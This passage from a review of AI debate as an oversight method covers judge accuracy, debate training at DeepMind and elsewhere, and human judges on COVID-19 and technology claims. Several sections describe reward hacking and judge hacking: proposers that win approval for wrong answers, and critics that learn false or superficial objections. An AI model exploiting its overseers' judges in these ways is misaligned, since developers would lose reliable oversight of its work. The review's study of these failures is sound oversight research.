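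Debate beat consultancy in two of three additional pairings on competition mathematics. In one of those two, which used the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 75.0% when it saw only the solution, 68.2% after a consultant had defended it and 74.6% after a full debate, so the critic only recovered the accuracy lost to the consultant's advocacy.

### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, but a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as a correct one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common reply as its belief. They then dropped every question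 on which rewording changed any model's view, which left 145 of 300.

The four models then debated one another in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of them won more often when defending what they seemed to believe, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without being told its beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

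The judge's own opinions may explain this mismatch. In debates where both models spoke at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model argued for it. If models tend to share moral views, a sincere debater would often be arguing for what the judge already thought. Judge accuracy has no meaning on such questions, so the experiment can't show whether the sincere debaters deserved to win.

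When one model replied to the other within each round, the second speaker won far more often than chance in nearly every match-up. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of speaking order on judge accuracy, perhaps because their questions had right answers.

### Wider gaps in ability

Judges will probably fall further behind as debaters improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effect of this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, and fitted lines showing how debating and judging skill change with general ability.

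On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters neither helped nor hurt the judge. The pattern on QuALITY was similar, which is less encouraging than the rising trend Khan and colleagues found. Engels and colleagues find it promising that judges improved while debaters became no better at misleading them.

They used the fitted lines to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step:

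chance that the chain succeeds = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step

For a total gap of 400 rating points, at which voters prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time, the estimated chance of success with debate is 51.7%. That chance falls further when the chain has to supervise stronger systems. For comparison, a judge guessing between two answers in a single debate would be right half the time. The estimate comes from a model fitted to 2025 systems, and nobody has run such a chain.

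### Results side by side

The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, except in the rows for Elasky and colleagues, which use macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues reported their accuracies in charts, so their rows show only the direction. Michael and colleagues didn't test unaided judges, but nearly all their judges began close to 50%, so the table uses 50% as the unaided accuracy.

| Study and task | Debaters | Judge | Hidden from the judge | Gain over an unaided judge | Gain over consultancy |
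|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, stories, one turn | Human writers | Crowd workers | Story open for 90 seconds | +1 to +5 (−2 to −5 if the unaided judge has the quotes) | Not tested |
| Parrish and colleagues, stories, two turns | Human writers | Selected freelancers | Story open for 5 minutes | −3 (unaided judge has the quotes) | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, stories | Skilled people | People | Whole story | About +34 | +10 |
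| Michael and colleagues, stories | GPT-4 | People | Whole story | About +28 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Whole story | +28 | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, stories | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Whole story | +28 | +22 |
| Kenton and colleagues, three text-based tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | Source text | Better, except for Gemma 7B | Better |
| Kenton and colleagues, knowledge, mathematics and logic | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | Nothing | Better for one judge, unclear for one, worse for two | Better |
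| Kenton and colleagues, images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nothing | No clear difference | Better |
| Elasky and colleagues, grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Nothing | +19 | +14 |
| Elasky and colleagues, grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | +15 | +16 |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Nothing | +17 | +14 (+7 with a simpler prompt) |
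| Elasky and colleagues, code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Nothing | 0 | +1 |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Nothing | +1 | 0 |

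## Does the gain last when debaters are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the experiments so far mostly tested models without training them to debate, or used best-of-N sampling, which can only choose among arguments the model would already write. Training changes the model, so an argument it would almost never have produced before can become its usual one.

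In an invented example, one draft in 10,000 contains a feature that makes the judge approve wrong answers. Picking the best of 16 drafts would uncover it about once in 600 attempts. A training run that generates 100,000 drafts would produce it about ten times, and each time the reward would make it a little more common. If the feature works on every question, the model may end up using it in most of its answers. This would be judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

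### Early attempts on reading questions

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. Versions of Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier trials at the company the models had failed to engage with each other. The argument the judge preferred earned a reward that grew with the strength of the preference, and the losing argument earned an equal penalty. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions.

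The debaters' Elo ratings rose, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions went from 73.1% to 77.7%. But both accuracy figures cover the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so the improvement seems to come from training the judge. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings, he found no strong trend. He thought the most likely reason was the models' limited ability.

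Arnesen, Rein and Michael did report a trend in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, against a fixed judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They had first tuned the judge on human verdicts from studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, because the ordinary version sided with consultants 72% of the time. For each speech in a practice debate, the model wrote two versions, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer whichever version left the judge more confident in the answer that speech defended.

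The fully trained model won 67% of its matches against the other versions, up from 31% for the version they started with. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. When the team trained consultants in the same way, the judge accepted about half of their answers, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as its starting version. The trained consultant seemed to quote fewer, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated the first. An ordinary GPT-4o judge also evaluated the speeches. Debaters that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge used in training.

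Arnesen and colleagues then varied how much of the opposing case the judge could see. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

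Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from giving the judge both sides. The replies added little, and judges were as accurate after one round, with no replies, as after two. An 8B model was probably too weak to find many ways of fooling GPT-4-Turbo, so the study doesn't show what a stronger model would learn.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model that surpassed its judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a model's verdicts instead of people's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task properly, and judge hacking is one form of it.

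The team, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. A proposer writes a solution ending in a final answer. A critic reads it and writes a critique. Both are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, working from different instructions, and both can reason at length in private before they write. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The votes set both rewards:

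proposer's reward = votes accepting the answer ÷ 8

critic's reward = 1 − proposer's reward

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one side gains only when the other loses. The judge doesn't change during training. On its own, it solves 66.7% of the validation problems, which the team held back from training. The proposer starts slightly below that and soon passes it, as a new model might outgrow the older one supervising it.

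The team compared debate training with two other methods. In the one-player baseline, there is no critic and the judge votes after reading only the solution. This is close to open consultancy, since the proposer defends an answer it chose. In the other method, an answer key replaces the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what the training could achieve. In debate and the one-player baseline, the researchers use the answer key only to measure accuracy, not to train the model.

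Team members Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post of the same title that developers would keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. The critic's role is to make the reward accurate, and it may even lie as long as the proposer's answers improve. The proposer's accuracy therefore matters most, but the earlier debate experiments mostly measured the judge's accuracy.

### Nearly half the gap

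| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stayed level |

To express the gain, the team calculated how much of the distance between the baseline and the answer key debate had covered:

gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

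The 45% corresponds to a gain of only two points, and it is sensitive to the scores at either end. The answer-key score comes from a single training run. If another run had reached 78.3%, the share would be 37%, and at 76.3% it would be 57%. The team puts the probability that debate's peak is really the higher one at 99.9%, but concedes that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

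The bigger difference came after the peak, when the proposer trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, so the judge was approving more and more wrong answers. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other models, where self-play against a model judge raised the judge's approval while true accuracy stayed flat.

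To track how reliable the judge was, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

reliability = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A score of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts have no relation to the truth. Some invented figures for 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones show why plain accuracy would hide the problem:

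| Stage of training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |

Late in training, the judge can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but its accuracy has fallen by only nine points. In the real experiment, reliability declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

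With debate, accuracy falls much less when training continues past the peak, and this matters more than the extra two points. Developers would use a model judge where they have no answer key, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The researchers don't fully understand why the critic protected the judge, but a side experiment suggests why models learn to hack the judge so easily without one. They repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The model trained on the answer key then did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained against the judge had a much smaller gap between its rewards on the two sets. A judge probably makes the same mistakes on many problems, so a way of exploiting them carries over to new problems more easily than a mathematical skill does.

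Two simpler remedies led to faster hacking than the baseline. One showed the judge two solutions to compare. The other made the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps, which also lowered the proposer's peak accuracy.

The team also tried instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the same peak, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. They describe this as a mild test. A model with deceptive habits from earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

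The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because every vote for the proposer reduced its reward, and it behaved no differently from a critic told to attack. It had learned to point out steps the proposer really had skipped, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

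### Keeping the critic short

These results depend on a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy then collapsed. Once the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, the proposer gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it has nothing to learn from.

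The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge reads, so the critic could still reason privately at any length, and the proposer's solution had no limit. Results were similar at all three settings, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Even then, the proposer's accuracy held up. Khan and colleagues had also capped the length of arguments, but only to keep matches between similar debaters fair, whereas in the DeepMind runs the limit kept the game from collapsing.

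Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can read the solution and attack its weakest point, while the proposer has to write a solution that holds up against any critique. They see some benefit in this, because the proposer has to make its solutions very convincing. But they found that many critiques relied on superficial appeals to the judge, even with the limit in place.

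A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, so the limit may lead the judge to approve a flawed solution. This may not happen often on competition problems, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong, but it would probably matter more for a long research report or a large piece of software. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way, and they would like to find a looser restriction.

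In a separate experiment, the team froze the proposer and trained the critic using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly. When it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending the solution or attacking it, it improved only slowly. It was better at telling right from wrong than at getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its first verdict.

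### An extra round for a weaker judge

The judge in the main experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it may not have needed much help. To test a judge that needed more, the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and held its replies to under 50 words. They then compared training with a proposer alone, with a proposer and a critic, and with a proposer that also answers the critique.

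With this judge, the proposer alone began hacking very quickly. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for longer, and adding the proposer's reply kept it reliable for longer still. The reply had given no advantage with the normal judge, but here it made the three-turn version nearly as accurate as the two-turn version had been with the normal judge.

Earlier studies found that replies hardly helped. Elasky and colleagues, for example, got almost all their gain from the critic's opening stance. The DeepMind result suggests that replies matter when the judge can't do the checking itself, though that result comes from one artificially weakened judge.

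The transcripts were less encouraging than the scores. With the weak judge, the critic often claimed errors that weren't in the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The proposer's replies also became heated. Still, in the three-turn version, the weak judge's short verdicts went back to discussing the mathematics. Its reliability started lower than the normal judge's had in the two-turn version, but fell at about the same rate.

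### Why other results look different

At about the same time, another team trained Qwen models on competition mathematics with a very similar game. With a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, though less accurate than with an answer key. But the judge got worse as training went on. The critics learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

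The proposer can improve even when the judge makes many mistakes, because training depends on the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. If a judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn at the start. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in its easier dataset, and judging them was nearly as easy. They think this is why the other team shortened the model's private reasoning, to leave room for improvement. In their own experiment, both the proposer and the critic had plenty to learn. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions also has few real errors to report, so raising false objections may be its best way to win.

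Word limits probably explain some of the difference too. The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind limit, and always spoke last. DeepMind's critics also dominated the game until the researchers shortened their critiques. Both teams therefore found that an unrestricted critic dominates, and their findings conflict less than the headline results suggest. But the projects also differ in models, problems and scale, and the Qwen team showed runs from only one random seed, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

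A third result gives reason to doubt that the critic needs training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling as an easier substitute for training, on 28 programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker Qwen model acted as the judge, estimating the probability that a solution was correct after reading each critique. The researchers could strengthen the solver or the critic separately by choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest or the critiques that lowered its rating most.

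On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding a critic removed that effect and raised accuracy. But picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of task. In a follow-up, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's ratings over several critiques.

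The results varied across the ten programming problems. A stronger critic helped on five, usually by finding an input that made the program fail. On one problem where even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, choosing the most damaging critique lowered accuracy.

In one of the published examples, the more persuasive of two critiques led the judge to the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer offered a wrong formula. Both critiques tested it on a line of three points with the walker starting in the middle, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also arrived at 6, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique put the true answer at 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia presents this as a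 successful counterexample. The formula does fail here, but the true answer is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first end and then four more, on average, to reach the other.

Arcadia's finding seems to conflict with DeepMind's. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. One possible reason for the difference is that Sonnet 4.6 was far stronger than its judge from the beginning, whereas the DeepMind model began at about its judge's level. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and an untrained critic may meet that condition in Arcadia's set-up but not in DeepMind's.

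Best-of-N sampling may also miss effects that training would reveal. It starts afresh on every problem, so a proposer can't learn a habit that works against the same critic on thousands of problems, and a critic that keeps adapting should be most useful against such habits. Arcadia adds that its proposers may have faced too little pressure to start fooling an ordinary critic, and that its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Its results therefore don't settle whether strengthening the critic helps, does nothing or does harm. DeepMind's evidence on this question is also limited, because its frozen-critic runs were preliminary and the paper gives no figures for them.

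## Do people judge better after hearing two opposed AIs?

The DeepMind and Arcadia experiments used models as judges, but a tool meant to improve human judgment has to work on people, who usually already have opinions on a question. Khan and colleagues avoided that complication by testing people on stories they knew nothing about. Two later teams held debates about real-world claims and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. Other researchers showed people arguments for both answers without a debate, which is easier to build into a product but gives neither side a chance to reply.

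### One adviser or two on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many have firm views. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Sound general beliefs aren't enough to judge such claims correctly. For example, someone convinced that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

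Each judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, linking to the articles they relied on. The judge could question either copy during the debate, then gave a final verdict. The study included 448 debates, and 448 consultancies in which a single copy of GPT-4o argued.

| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
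|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Both groups' accuracy rose by about 7 points during debates, but consultancies lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.

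Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may narrow the gap in performance between people with different beliefs. But the result was not significant (p = 0.13) when their test accounted for each person judging many claims, so the pattern may be due to chance in this sample of 68 people.

In the published counts, a lone consultant strongly swayed judges, who ended up right in 84% of sessions when it defended the correct verdict and 37% when it defended the wrong one. GPT-5 mini had swayed investors about as strongly. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first verdict, mainstream judges kept that verdict only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. But sceptics accepted correct advice against their first verdict almost as often as mainstream judges did (72% compared with 78%), so they weren't simply harder to persuade. The four percentages comparing sceptics with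 mainstream judges are each based on only 40 to 76 sessions.

Debate also helped people judge how much to trust themselves. The team measured this with the Brier score, where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges began at about 0.27 under both protocols. They scored 0.231 after debates, where they heard two advisers, and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard one. So after a debate judges did slightly better than if they had always said 50%, but after a consultancy they did worse.

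The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, it reports that judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The 10-point lead came from the COVID-19 sessions, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4 points.

### Ten technologies and a false belief

Carro and Mester, who had run the debates about moral dilemmas, worked with a larger team on the second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They wanted subjects on which people would have weaker opinions, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and lab-grown embryo models.

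For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten specific questions, each with a true and a false answer. For example, one true general belief is that humans have built supersonic aircraft, and the false version is that they haven't managed to. One of the specific questions asks about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the US banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably find the false answer more natural. Before the debates, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time.

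Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates and acted as the consultant. Each participant saw one debate or consultancy and answered the specific question before and after it. The table shows all five groups.

| What the group did | People | Began with the true / false general belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 48 / 32 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
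| Read a debate | 92 | 47 / 45 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 41 / 48 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 77 / 50 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 57 / 48 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The team aimed for half of each group to start from the false general belief. The second group came close, but only 32 of the 80 people in consultancy started from that belief. These groups also add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the paper's total of 507 participants.

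Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after the team's correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). It is the paper's main result, and it comes from the group that started lowest and so had the most room to improve. The last two groups read the same kind of debate before their discussions, so all three groups can be combined. Of those 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right beforehand and 190 (58.6%) afterwards. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 away from it. If debates were equally likely to move people in either direction, a split that uneven would appear less than once in a thousand times. The benefit therefore looks real, but closer to 10 percentage points than 16.

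Final accuracy is still low. This group got 53 of 92 answers right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The team also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the experiment leaves this open. People who read a debate on one question and then answered another from the same topic were right 58.4% of the time, much like those who answered the debated question. But that figure is not significantly above guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

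The judges in the 2024 reading experiment reached 88% accuracy, but they had verified quotes, and the technology debaters could offer nothing comparable. In one published debate, the first debater points out that the Concorde began passenger service in 1976 and that the US had already banned civil supersonic flight over its territory. The second debater replies that the research never produced a reliable aircraft, and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers the Concorde will recognize that the reply is wrong, but anyone who doesn't has no way to check which of the two confident accounts is true.

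Missing quotes are probably not the whole explanation. The 2024 team had also trained and selected its judges, while the technology study used members of the public who each read one debate of about 600 words. Many of those people also held a false belief that fitted the false answer. Accuracy in that group rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, so most were still wrong. Rahman and colleagues' judges, who received links to articles but no checked quotes, reached 70%, between the other two groups.

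### A second adviser mostly protects right answers

An opposing AI could help judges by correcting those who start out wrong or by stopping an adviser from misleading those who start out right. The percentages published in both studies are detailed enough to separate these two effects.

| Claims and protocol | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
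| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Technology, debate (three groups) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

On both subjects, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one at least as often after hearing a lone adviser as after hearing two opposed advisers, even though the lone adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time. But people who started with the right answer (first column) gave it up two to three times as often after hearing one adviser as after hearing two.

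People tend to follow a lone adviser whichever side it argues for, and they change their minds less when it has an opponent. In the COVID-19 study, they switched answers in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies, and almost all the switches that debate prevented would have been mistakes.

The two studies' exact percentages can't be compared because their topics are too different, and all the sessions in the COVID-19 study come from the same 68 people. Still, the two teams found the same pattern with different models, judges and questions.

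### Votes and discussions

If one person's judgement after a debate is right 59% of the time, several people's judgements together might do better. For three judges who decide independently, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is:

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right 59% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time. With individual accuracy of 88%, the majority is right 96% of the time. With individual accuracy of 40%, it is right only 35% of the time, because voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong.

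The technology team simulated majority votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debates and in 62.5% afterwards, close to what the formula predicts for people of this accuracy. When the team weighted each vote in proportion to the voter's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure in the human part of the study.

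Weighting made little difference, however. After the debates, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45. The weighted vote was also two groups ahead before the debates, so both methods gained 14 groups. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the groups the team examined.

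Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When two to four people talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, which was in effect a second debate, one person discussed the question with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned to defend one of the answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

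### Model judges on the same claims

The same team gave its debates to model judges, this time without any assigned belief. These models already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

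Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma, the smallest model here, fell from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing. The team argues that a debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and that these facts were probably in the larger models' training data. That fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose judges gained little when nothing was hidden from them.

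In other runs, the researchers instructed each model judge to start from a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief after the debate. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with the false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges, improving from 4% to 20% with the false belief. The team points out that the instructions asked judges both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons, so some of these results may only show how each model resolved that conflict.

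Rahman and colleagues had found the opposite when they gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The debaters were also told whom they were addressing. Accuracy was 77.3% when they weren't, so tailoring the arguments made little difference. It is unclear why a persona should make a model a better judge, and the later study gives reason to doubt that it does so in general.

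When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel and had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because a judge in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. When the copies were free to disagree, a lone judge switched 25.8% of the time if its answer was right and 17.7% if it was wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. Like those panels, the human groups had members who didn't all start with the same blind spots, but the human groups didn't gain from discussion.

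### Arguments side by side, without a debate

A product could show a paragraph arguing for each answer more easily than it could stage a debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could then chat with a GPT-3.5 assistant before revising their answers. They knew the assistant was usually but not always right, and the team chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

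People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who only chatted with the assistant were right 69% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither group beat the assistant's own 75%. But on the questions the assistant got wrong, those who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). This analysis was unplanned, so the result needs replicating. If the whole 4-point difference came from that quarter of the questions, people who read both arguments would have been about 16 points more accurate on them.

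The arguments worked by making people defer less to the assistant. Participants who started undecided and shifted by the average amount would have ended up 83% sure of the assistant's answer if they had only chatted, and 74% sure if they had read both arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that adding an opponent also made model judges reject more correct answers, but Recchia and colleagues did not see this in their participants.

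Readers of both arguments had worse Brier scores. The assistant was right three times out of four, so people who trusted it firmly usually scored well. With a less reliable assistant, readers of both arguments might well score better.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Eighty crowd workers checked factual claims using either a search engine or a model's explanations. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing an explanation of why the claim was true next to one of why it was false reduced that reliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than search did.

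Shi and colleagues (2024) tracked people's eye movements as they read about controversial issues, in one condition through a debate among several AI personas. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that the debates shifted beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but gave some protection to readers strongly prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. Controversial issues often have no agreed answer, so a shift in belief would not have shown that people were judging better.

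A plain second opinion similarly reduces trust in the first adviser, whether or not that trust is deserved. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that always adding a second opinion to an AI's recommendation made people follow it less when it was wrong, but also less when it was right. Letting people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one partly prevented the drop in following correct recommendations.

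### Does equal space lend credit to a false claim?

Critics of balanced journalism would object to all of these designs, because readers who see a settled fact and its denial given equal space may conclude that the matter is open. Experiments have found this effect, which researchers call false balance. In Dixon and Clarke (2013), *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, people who read a news article presenting both sides of the supposed link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many experts took each side of a question. Adding a comment from one expert on each side made it harder for them to tell near-unanimous questions from contested ones, even though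 they had the numbers.

AI debate also gives the false answer an equal share of the words, and an equally skilled advocate.

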